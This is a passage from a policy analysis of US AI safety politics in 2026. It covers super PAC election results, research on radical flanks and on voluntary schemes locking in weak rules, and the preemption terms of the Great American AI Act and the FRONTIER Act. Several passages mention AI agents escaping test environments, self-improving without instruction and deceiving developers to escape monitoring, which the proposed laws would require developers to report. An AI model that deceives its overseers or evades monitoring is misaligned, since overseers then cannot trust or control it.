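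Overall win rates are a poor guide to a super PAC's power. When CNBC counted, 25 of the 28 primary candidates Leading the Future supported had won, as had every Public First candidate except Bores. But a network can easily produce such figures by backing favorites. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argued that such committees get much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the losses had reduced this fear.

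Safety advocates should be just as careful in interpreting their own wins. Public First supported Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and he won Nancy Pelosi's House seat, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reported. His career is good evidence that a legislator can fight for mandates, and lose once, without ruining his prospects. But Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans in that election, so most Democratic candidates with any kind of support did well.

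### One coalition or many?

Leicht, in *The Flood*, drew a different lesson from New York in July 2026. Many employees of AI companies were about to become rich as their firms went public, and he feared that those who cared about safety would give their money to the same few groups. When one network endorses a candidate, its rival has a reason to attack that candidate, both to keep an opponent out of Congress and to claim a victory. Both networks then spend in the same districts, and their money largely cancels out. He thought the attacking side could offset its rival's spending at a fraction of the cost. He could point to spending of $8 million against $19 million, although that leaves out Bloomberg's contribution.

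His larger worry was that politicians would avoid the subject altogether. AI money tends to turn any race it enters into a race about AI, and he reported that congressional leaders, whom he did not name, were encouraging members not to take a stand. He also objected to the ad campaign that ARI, which has ties to Public First, ran against Representative Lori Trahan over a draft bill that included much of what safety advocates wanted. He thought other legislators might conclude that proposing any new idea on AI would get them scolded and targeted with an attack ad.

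Leicht's remedy was to fund many separate groups with different politics, so that a national security hawk, a pro-business moderate and a left-wing populist could each hear the case for safety from someone they trusted. Opponents would find it harder to campaign against "AI safety" if its advocates did not all belong to one recognizable cluster of organizations.

Leicht himself set out a serious case for the opposite strategy. On this view, Democrats will probably drive any regulation of technology, and a Democrat cannot build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. Donors should therefore put all their money behind one coalition that includes those groups. Small independent organizations would only divide the effort and give legislators an excuse to wait. Leicht replied that this overrates what extra money can do. He argued that persuading a politician to care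 about AI safety is fairly cheap, while getting one elected is so expensive that even $19 million may not be enough.

The fight over federal limits on state laws partly supports the case for unity. The groups opposing those limits stayed united through several attempts to impose them, while the industry side could not agree on what to offer. But the opponents remained separate organizations, coordinating through monthly calls without merging their money or their views on other subjects. Leicht recommends something similar, but with groups whose opinions vary more about what a good law would contain.

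The November election results do not settle the question either. Public First sought allies in both parties, and most of the Republicans it backed lost. Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, which are more partisan, tried to make AI industry money a political liability, and every candidate they opposed in the general election lost. Gage warned that most of the candidates they opposed were Republicans in a bad year for the party. Public First's bipartisan strategy looks foolish after one Democratic landslide, but it may still be needed to get 60 votes in the Senate.

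### Do bold demands make modest ones more acceptable?

Advocates of mandates sometimes make the stronger claim that their campaign helps the institute by making the institute look moderate. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and researchers have tested whether radical flanks help or harm the rest of the movement.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read a fixed description of a moderate group and a description of another group in the same movement, whose tactics and agenda the researchers varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants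 identified with it more and were more willing to support it.

But radical tactics produced this effect, not a radical agenda. The sponsors of SB 1047 made bolder demands than the supporters of the institute, but they used much the same tactics: they wrote letters, met legislators and negotiated amendments. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect that SB 1047 made the institute more popular. The participants were also members of the public judging groups they had just read about, whereas a senator hears from lobbyists and party leaders and may have known the advocates for years.

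Field evidence suggests the effect is real but small. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022 (*Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so something else in those weeks may have contributed.

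Older experiments deal with demands alone. Cialdini and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*, asked students to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for an afternoon. About 17 percent agreed when asked directly, compared with 50 percent of those who had first refused a far larger request, to counsel delinquents every week for two years. In a second experiment, the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. About 11 percent agreed, compared with 56 percent when the same person made both requests.

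This fits the history of SB 53 well. Wiener asked Newsom for a demanding law, was refused, and came back with a lighter one. The approach offers less to the institute, because the companies and trade groups that were its main supporters in Congress had never asked for a mandate. A group such as Encode, which wants both, might gain by asking a legislator for audits and then settling for codification. But even that is a stretch, because the evidence comes from small groups of students deciding how to spend an afternoon.

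A bold demand may influence companies more than voters or legislators. Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups rose as more radical ones became prominent in the 1960s. AI companies could likewise support a voluntary institute because they fear a mandate. However, OpenAI signed the first letter in favor of funding the institute's parent agency in April 2024, months before SB 1047 came close to passing. It has also had commercial reasons to want federal testing, even without the threat of state regulation.

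## Can a voluntary scheme make a binding law harder to pass later?

A law that codified the testing institute without imposing a mandate could make a later mandate harder to pass, but the risk looks modest and depends on what else the law contains. This effect, called lock-in, could happen in several ways. Voters and lawmakers might feel that someone was already dealing with AI's dangers. Companies might fight a mandate harder if they had a milder scheme to fall back on. The institute's staff might not want duties that would damage their relations with the companies whose models they test. Congress might consider the subject closed and leave a weak law alone for decades.

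Some scholars of climate policy expect the reverse, that weak early measures prepare the way for strict ones.

### Do people stop asking for rules?

Most of the evidence on public opinion comes from environmental policy, where companies have run voluntary programs for decades. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested whether companies could use modest programs to prevent strict rules, in experiments on voters, government officials and activists reached through Audubon, a bird conservation group. These programs made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

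A lawmaker who hears that most of the leading AI companies already let CAISI test their models may see less need for a law requiring it.

Later work found a much weaker effect on the public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the US population. (ESG refers to companies' environmental, social and governance commitments.) In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste before giving their opinion of a law requiring deposits on bottles. The pledges improved the company's image but had no significant effect on support for the law. They also did not make Coca-Cola more persuasive when it argued for or against the law.

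The researchers designed the second experiment around conditions in which opinions should move easily. They picked an obscure subject, insecticides that harm bees, and told participants about Walmart's efforts to deal with the problem. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Two reactions seem to have partly offset each other. Participants thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, which was associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less.

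Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide program and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had absorbed the information, support fell by less than 2 points. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase support for legislation, depending on a person's politics.

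A voluntary scheme therefore probably has little effect on public demand for AI laws. But the replication covered only members of the public, so the evidence for lock-in among officials and activists, whose opinions count most in a fight over an audit clause, is still unchallenged. Kim and colleagues also noted that little can be concluded from their results about companies that lobby regulators directly.

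The testing institute is also a government program, whereas Coca-Cola made its own pledges. Six experiments published in 2019 are a closer comparison because both the mild measure and the strict one were government policies. Three behavioral scientists asked participants whether they would introduce a tax of $40 per ton on carbon emissions. Some participants could also choose a nudge, a policy that steers people without forcing them, which in this case would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Support for the tax fell when the nudge was on offer, even though participants could choose both.

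| Comparison | Support for the tax alone, or decided first | Support with the nudge on offer, or decided first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as costly, with the electricity nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as costly, with an unrelated nudge on retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge decided before the tax | 61% | 43% |
| Nudge decided before the tax, by alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
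| Nudge decided first, after a statement that it would achieve little | 70% | 72% |

The unrelated nudge had no effect, so reluctance to adopt two policies at once does not explain the result. The result also appeared among the alumni, even though more than half of them had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

The order of the decisions affected support only for the tax. People who decided on the tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge, which about 86 percent supported. If lawmakers react the same way, advocates can ask for a mandate first without losing support for the institute, but asking for the institute first may reduce support for the mandate.

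The last row of the table shows that when the researchers explained how little the nudge would do, offering it no longer reduced support for the tax, and the nudge stayed as popular as before. Advocates can likewise support the institute while saying plainly that it is not enough, much as the Alliance for Secure AI did when it asked Congress to follow the Senate's codification bill with more legislation.

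These experiments recorded hypothetical choices in a single sitting, so they cannot show whether the effect lasts for years. A carbon tax also raises the price of driving and heating, while a mandate on AI developers would cost most voters nothing they would notice. Support for the tax recovered when the researchers told people that the revenue could reduce other taxes. People who favor a voluntary scheme should therefore find it easier to also support a mandatory audit of OpenAI than a tax on gasoline.

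### What companies gain by defeating a mandate

Companies may fight a mandate harder if they expect its defeat to bring them something they want. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, built a mathematical model of this with three stages:

1. The firms in a polluting industry decide whether to clean up on their own.
2. A regulator decides whether to propose a pollution tax, which the legislature may reject.
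3. If the tax fails, the regulator can offer a voluntary program that subsidizes any firm adopting cleaner technology. The subsidy stands for benefits such as technical advice and good publicity.

The model assumes that the tax is less likely to pass the more the industry stands to lose from it, since firms with more at stake lobby harder. Those losses include the subsidy that firms would have received if the tax had failed. Suppose a mandate would cost an industry 100. Defeating it is then worth 100 to the industry, or 120 if defeat also brings a subsidized program worth 20. If each extra 10 at stake lowers the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points, the prospect of the program would reduce a 50 percent chance to 40 percent.

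Firms would also have less reason to improve their own conduct. In the model, they clean up voluntarily only to prevent a tax, and they don't want to prevent a subsidy. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) likewise models a firm that regulates itself to avoid government rules. If AI developers publish safety plans partly for that reason, they could publish weaker ones when they expect the government to settle for voluntary testing.

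The extra 20 appears only if companies lose the voluntary program when the mandate passes. Congress could easily keep both, as the draft Great American AI Act would. If Congress had already codified the center, developers would have its help whether or not a mandate followed, and defeating the mandate would again be worth only 100. On this reasoning, advocates should worry less about codifying the center early than about asking for a mandate first and keeping codification as a fallback.

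The calculation changes if a mandate would worsen the terms of voluntary testing. A later law might remove the House codification bill's limit on how regulators use developers' information. Developers would want to keep that limit, so part of the 20 would come back.

Lyon and Maxwell also warned against assuming that a voluntary program is the reason a strict law failed. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy. Business groups organized about 1,400 lobbies against it, won exemptions that left it full of loopholes, and forced the White House to withdraw it by June. In October the administration proposed a climate plan based on subsidies and voluntary programs instead. These programs came after the tax was defeated, so they could not have caused its defeat. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Lyon and Maxwell that they typically used voluntary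 programs where they had no legal power to do more.

The White House's decision in June 2026 to set up voluntary testing, after officials had discussed licensing, raises a similar question. The milder option may have let the White House avoid a license requirement it would otherwise have adopted. Or the White House may never have been willing to require licenses, in which case voluntary testing was the most advocates could have gotten. No public evidence settles which is true, but the administration was trying to reduce regulation in general, so it probably would have rejected licensing even without a voluntary option.

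### How AI companies used the institute

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 but signed the October 2024 letter in favor of codifying the institute. This pattern worries advocates of mandates, but it does not by itself show the companies' motives, since a company could support the institute for reasons unrelated to its opposition to the bill.

The evidence of lock-in would be stronger if the companies had argued that the institute made SB 1047 unnecessary. OpenAI came close when it argued that a bill concerned with national security belonged at the federal level. That argument opposed action by California but left open whether federal rules should be binding. But Congress had no binding bill near passage in 2024, so in practice OpenAI was asking for a voluntary federal institute and no mandate anywhere.

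The October letter does not mention SB 1047, state laws or compulsory rules. Newsom had already vetoed the bill, so nobody needed to cite the institute as an argument against it.

Senator Todd Young's office collected statements from five organizations endorsing the 2026 Senate bill, and they likewise did not present it as a substitute for binding rules. The Center for Data Innovation, part of a technology policy think tank, came closest when it praised the bill's "voluntary standards and safety mechanisms necessary for American leadership in AI". The center did not say that voluntary measures are sufficient, though a reader could infer it from that phrase.

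Newsom made the clearest use of the institute in an argument against a mandate when he praised its work in his veto message. The institute gave him a respectable alternative to mention, though he did not claim that California no longer needed to act because of it.

Companies' positions have also changed more than a simple theory of lock-in would predict. OpenAI later supported the Illinois audit law, and Anthropic backed both the institute and the California bills, so voluntary testing has not permanently set either company against mandates.

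The voluntary outside audits that the White House announced in December 2026 may provide a better test. Members of the new Congress will probably propose mandatory audits, and the companies can respond that they already have auditors. If the companies make that argument, advocates will see how well it persuades legislators.

### Would the institute resist becoming a regulator's partner?

An institute that depends on voluntary access has reason to keep developers happy. CAISI staff who publicly called for compulsory audits might have a harder time getting access to the next model. NIST also owes much of its good standing with industry to not being a regulator. Its leaders could reasonably fear that companies would share less if they saw CAISI as an arm of a regulator.

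There is little direct evidence of such behavior at CAISI. No public record shows its staff opposing a mandate, and federal agencies rarely take positions on bills without White House approval. Pressure from companies is also hard to separate from pressure from the administration, which stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

Britain may be an example. Its institute became the best-funded body of its kind while the Labour government put off the binding rules it had promised. Ministers could point to a respected testing program when asked what they were doing about AI. But they also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain and had reason to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration, and either motive alone could explain the delay.

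A testing body can also supply the best arguments for a mandate. If its staff find a dangerous flaw that a company has missed, or a company refuses to fix one, their account would carry more authority with legislators than an advocacy group's, provided it reaches them. A statute might work against lock-in here, because the House bill would require a yearly report to Congress, while the center can now keep its findings to itself.

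Confidential cooperation and strict regulation can coexist if the law separates them. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report their own mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it and agrees not to use the reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. The FAA also licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and can ground an airline. The protection covers what people volunteer and does not limit the government's power to demand information by other means. Congress could similarly state in CAISI's information clause that the clause does not restrict any later duty to report.

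### A weak law that lasted 40 years

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and did not overhaul its main provisions until 2016. The act let about 62,000 chemicals already on the market stay there without new tests. The EPA could order a company to test one only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people were exposed to it, and it often could not get that evidence without the tests.

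Restricting a chemical was even harder, because the EPA had to prove an "unreasonable risk" and choose the least burdensome way to control it. In 1989, after ten years of work, the agency banned most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The EPA never completed another such ban under the original law. It turned in part to voluntary programs, and in 1998 it asked companies to volunteer basic safety data on some 2,800 widely used chemicals.

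Senator Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced bills to strengthen the act from 2005 until his death in 2013. Congress passed an overhaul named after him in 2016, after the main chemical industry association began supporting a new law. By then several states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own, and companies wanted one national system.

The 1976 act is a real example of lock-in, but unlike the bills to codify CAISI, it was formally a mandate. It was weak because it set legal tests that companies could enforce against the EPA in court, and only Congress could remove those tests. A statute that creates a voluntary center gives companies much less to defend, and Congress could later require audits in a separate law without repealing any of it. The main exception is the House bill's limit on the use of developers' information, which a regulator might need Congress to change.

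The chemicals act is therefore a better warning about weak mandates than about voluntary institutes. If a federal law let officials block a dangerous model only after they proved that no milder step would work, they could end up in the EPA's position. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 carry less of this risk because they do not require officials to meet a standard of proof before protecting the public.

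Congress added provisions to the chemicals act on asbestos in schools in 1986, radon in 1988 and lead paint in 1992, but left the core of the act unchanged until 2016. Legislators evidently found it easier to add new parts than to repair old ones. That history is mildly encouraging for advocates who want to codify CAISI first and add duties later, but it suggests that those who accept a badly written duty may struggle to fix it.

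The House codification bill would also expire after five years, whereas the 1976 act set no deadline for its main powers. Congress often extends expiring laws with few changes, but a deadline gives advocates a date on which someone has to reopen the subject. The expiry clause therefore has some value for anyone who fears lock-in, even though it would leave the center less secure.

### When weak measures lead to strict ones

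The opposing theory comes from research on climate policy. Many economists regard a tax or other price on carbon as the cheapest way to cut emissions, but governments have struggled to pass one. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner observed in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that California and the European Union began by supporting clean energy. That support lowered the cost of the technology and helped build up businesses that stood to gain from further emissions cuts.

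*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) lists four barriers to strict policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would pay, weak institutions, and free riding, in which other jurisdictions undercut the one that acts. An early policy can weaken one of these barriers and so make a stricter policy possible later. To prove that this has happened, a researcher must identify the barrier, explain how the first policy weakened it, and show that this led to the stricter policy.

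In 2000, solar power in Germany needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. The government guaranteed producers a fixed price for many years and a connection to the grid. As the industry grew, costs fell sharply, and manufacturers and investors began to lobby for the policy. Germany's target for renewable electricity rose from 20 percent by 2020 to at least 80 percent by 2050. California's target rose from 20 percent to 50 percent by 2030, and its renewable energy businesses helped defeat a 2010 ballot measure against the state's climate law.

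*Step-by-Step* says that political scientist Nina Kelsey, who co-wrote it, has called this process a "green spiral", in which each round of policy strengthens the industry that then campaigns for the next one.

The spiral can also stall. Pahle and colleagues warned of "bad" lock-in, in which the groups that benefit from a first policy resist improvements to it. Subsidies are hard to withdraw once an industry relies on them. German households and businesses paid for renewable power through an electricity surcharge, which rose from about €36 to €53 per megawatt-hour between 2012 and 2013 and drew strong public criticism. The government kept renewable power expanding by reforming the scheme, and by 2016 it had exempted more than 2,100 companies from at least part of the surcharge.

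Starting with a voluntary scheme may not reduce how strict a later law has to be. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization*, Luo, Peng and colleagues compared two paths to the same long-term emissions in the United States, one starting with subsidies and the other with penalties. The subsidy-first path still needed penalties of similar size later. The model covers emissions and costs, so it doesn't show whether the subsidies would make those penalties easier to pass.

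For AI, the theory works only if the institute reduces the obstacles to a mandate. CAISI could lower costs by developing tests that every company can use, so that fewer new tests would be needed if testing became mandatory. It could also build up the expert staff that a mandate would need. Both depend on funding, and an office with $20 million a year and frequent changes of leadership may not make enough progress on either.

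Codifying CAISI would do less to reduce opposition from the companies that would pay for a mandate. Solar manufacturers in Germany wanted higher targets because they would sell more panels. CAISI's main customers are AI developers, who already get expert testing without a mandate, and a stricter law would bring them mostly new obligations. The closest equivalent to the solar industry in AI is the small group of independent auditors and testing firms. Compulsory audits would give them a guaranteed market, and they might lobby for more. A government center that tests models itself does little to create such firms. The Illinois audit law helps create them, and so would the voluntary audits the White House announced in December, if AI developers keep buying them.

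Companies that already follow strict practices could also come to support a mandate, because it would make their competitors bear the same costs. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it supported SB 53. But Anthropic was responding to a proposed mandate, and its support did not depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

The climate examples also began with binding laws. Germany required grid operators to accept renewable power, and California required its utilities to buy it. These examples are therefore better evidence for a step from a modest mandate to a stricter one, as from SB 53 to the Illinois law, than for a step from no mandate to a first one.

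In one American case, a small mandate led to a voluntary scheme. In 1986 Congress created a public register of toxic emissions and required companies to report what they released. Lyon and Maxwell described how the figures embarrassed large polluters such as Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, which began to reduce their emissions voluntarily. These companies then asked the EPA to recognize their efforts, and by most accounts the agency's best-known voluntary program on pollution grew out of those requests. Advocates who want mandates first could hope for something similar from disclosure laws, because a company that must publish its safety record has a reason to ask a government tester to vouch for it.

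### Lawmakers who moved from voluntary to binding

Senator Maria Cantwell's record is some of the best evidence against the idea that voluntary schemes make binding laws harder to pass later. In February 2026 she sponsored the voluntary codification bill for the second time, and on October 7 she released a plan that would make testing compulsory for frontier models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

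Under her plan, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. The standards would cover catastrophic dangers such as loss of control and AI agents that escape from secure test environments. Models with dangerous abilities would face closer review. The government and outside groups would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would also have to disclose risks to the public and report serious incidents, including any in which an AI system unsafely improved itself or other models without human instruction.

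Much of this would build on the work that the voluntary bill would codify. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might require national security experts, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. CAISI already works with experts from other agencies on biological weapons risks. Under the plan, NIST's voluntary work would thus provide the expertise for a compulsory system, as sequencing theory predicts.

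The theory may not explain Cantwell's change of position, though. Roll Call reported that concern about AI safety had increased radically in the months before she released the plan. The incidents and new models of 2026 could have persuaded her to seek binding rules whether or not she had ever supported the institute. The plan is also only the outline of a mandate, with no legislative text yet. The aide said that later negotiations would decide how to enforce it, possibly with civil or criminal penalties.

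In June and July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte put forward the House codification bill, the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, so he was able to work on voluntary and binding measures at the same time.

Cantwell and Obernolte both acted while codification was still only a proposal. Congress has not passed the law that is supposed to make a binding one harder to pass, so nobody has yet seen how members would behave afterward. Both legislators also know the subject well and have worked on it for years. Members who would vote once for a popular bill on a testing center and then turn to something else are the most likely to feel that Congress has dealt with AI, and a mandate would need their votes too.

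## Is codification worth a ban on state AI laws?

Codification alone looks like a poor reason to accept a ban on state AI laws, because the House already has a codification bill that doesn't include a ban. Advocates face a harder choice over whether to accept limits on the states in return for binding federal duties on developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made two such offers in the summer of 2026, and people who wanted stricter AI safety rules disagreed about both.

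### How the two came to be offered together

Supporters of preemption first tried to get it without giving much in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Obernolte supported this moratorium, which Bullock described as replacing the state laws with "essentially nothing". Senate Republicans tied it to federal broadband money and considered shortening it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it.

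An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill failed that December. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so companies that wanted the laws gone still needed Congress.

In March 2025, OpenAI proposed to the White House that companies get relief from state AI laws if they joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government, which a reworked AI Safety Institute might run. States would have lost their power over AI developers, who would have taken on no new legal duties.

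Obernolte had to offer more, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democratic support. According to Bullock, he spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill with preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had led her to support such a bill. Obernolte gave up little by including the institute, since he had sponsored a bill in 2024 to codify it. He conceded more by accepting new duties on developers.

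### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, as a 269-page discussion draft. They wanted comments from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, or $300 million in total, compared with $120 million over six years in the separate codification bill. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and hire more than 15 experts on special pay. But its statute would expire after three years, two years sooner than under the separate bill.

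Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, would have a year to publish a safety framework and start following it. Developers would also have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report safety incidents within 15 days. Twice a year, an auditor licensed by CAISI would check whether a large developer was complying and whether its precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

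CAISI would thus become partly a regulator, but the draft kept a clause written for a voluntary institute. That clause barred any government from regulating an activity on the basis of information about it that companies gave CAISI. CAISI would also receive the audit reports and refer violations to the attorney general, so a developer could argue that the clause stopped officials from acting on those reports.

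In exchange, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. The ban would start the day the act became law and last three years. The developers' duties would expire the same day as the ban. But large developers would have up to a year before the framework and audit duties took effect, so those two duties might apply for only two years.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that labor unions and consumer advocates objected to the draft immediately, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied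 that hardly any other federal bill came closer.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members introduced a revised bill that kept the duties but dropped the institute. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention CAISI and authorizes no money. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the Commerce secretary, would write the rules. From then on, advocates who wanted CAISI in statute had to rely on the separate bill, and a ban on state laws would be traded only for mandates.

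| | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing institute | CAISI in statute, with $100 million a year | No mention |
| Who must publish a framework | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Licensed audits twice a year | Yearly compliance audits, plus licensed assessments of the largest developers |
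| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Power to halt a model | None | Emergency orders by the Commerce secretary |
| State laws blocked | Any that specifically regulate model development | New duties on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting |
| Expiry | Three years | None |

The new thresholds would cover a company that had spent billions of investors' money on AI but sold little. They could also become outdated, because the under secretary could raise them but not lower them. Training gets more efficient over time, so a model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations may eventually be as dangerous as the models the bill covers. Only Congress could then bring it under the law.

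The bill has stricter rules on stolen models than California's and New York's laws, because developers would have to report unauthorized access to a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed assessor. At least every six months, the assessor would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and send its report to the government and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor would then give an opinion on whether it was enough. The company would not have to follow the assessor's advice. But an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic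 risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce secretary, who could halt the model.

An emergency order would work in stages:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
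3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it with a new finding each time. The developer can challenge a final order in federal court.

An order could stop a company from developing a model, using it internally or releasing it. Anyone who willfully violated an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Under the same section, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. If the act had been in force in June, and the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models on that ground, the department would have had to give reasons and offer a hearing. An official could still avoid the procedure by citing a lesser danger.

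The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Committees approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported later that month that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterm elections. The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

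### Which state laws would the bills block?

The June draft's effect depends on what "specifically regulating" means. Some commentators thought the draft would block only safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expected courts to read the phrase more broadly and consider what a law does in practice, regardless of its wording.

He based this on cases about other industries. Federal law bars states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from animals that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2012 because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate. If a state banned the sale of AI models trained in a certain way, a court might likewise treat the law as a rule about training.

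On this reading, the draft would block many laws that have little to do with catastrophes. Bullock's examples of laws it would probably block include a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, a Colorado law on automated decisions, and California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Laws that protect children from chatbots might also be blocked, because a company may be able to comply with them only by training its model differently.

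He worried more that the draft would also block laws that states had not yet passed. He expected AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026.

The FRONTIER Act names three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. It expressly leaves states free to protect minors, to regulate businesses that use AI, and to apply laws that do not single out AI developers. On its face it would also let a state ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because such a ban is not a rule about disclosure, audits or reporting. Developers would probably argue in court that a ban conflicts with the federal system.

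The clause on incidents is broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not limit them to frontier models or catastrophes. If a state required the maker of a small medical model to report errors that injured patients, the FRONTIER Act might block that requirement, even though its own reporting duty would not apply to such a company.

The bill is also unclear about which state laws it would block. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, but it doesn't define "new". If the word covers only obligations added after the act passed, California could keep enforcing SB 53. But then developers would have to follow three state laws as well as the federal one, and the sponsors want a single national standard. ARI, which helped lead the 2024 campaign to codify the institute, assumed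 that the bill would displace existing state safety laws immediately.

### What a California developer would have to do

ARI's assumption allows a year-by-year comparison. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had become law on January 1, 2027, and blocked the existing state laws that day. The developer in this example is based in California, sells its models nationwide and is large enough to need a licensed assessor.

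| Year | Under state laws alone | Under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents to states; send California summaries of risks from internal use | Report on each new model; report incidents within 72 hours and summarize internal risks every three months, once Commerce opens a channel (due by June 30) |
| 2028 | The same, plus a yearly audit under Illinois law | The same, plus a published framework that meets federal minimum standards, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
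| 2029 | The same, plus any stronger laws that states have passed | The same, plus licensed assessments, starting up to a year after Commerce licenses its first assessor |

The main loss comes in 2027. For a year, the developer would have no legal duty to publish a safety framework or follow its existing one. It would probably leave that framework online, but California could not fine it for violating it. Most incident reports would also have no federal channel for up to six months, although the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about an incident that put lives in imminent danger. The secretary's power to halt a model would apply from the first day.

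Starting in 2028, the federal duties would match or exceed those in today's state laws. The June draft would have left a similar gap in 2027, required frameworks and licensed audits in 2028 and 2029, and then expired.

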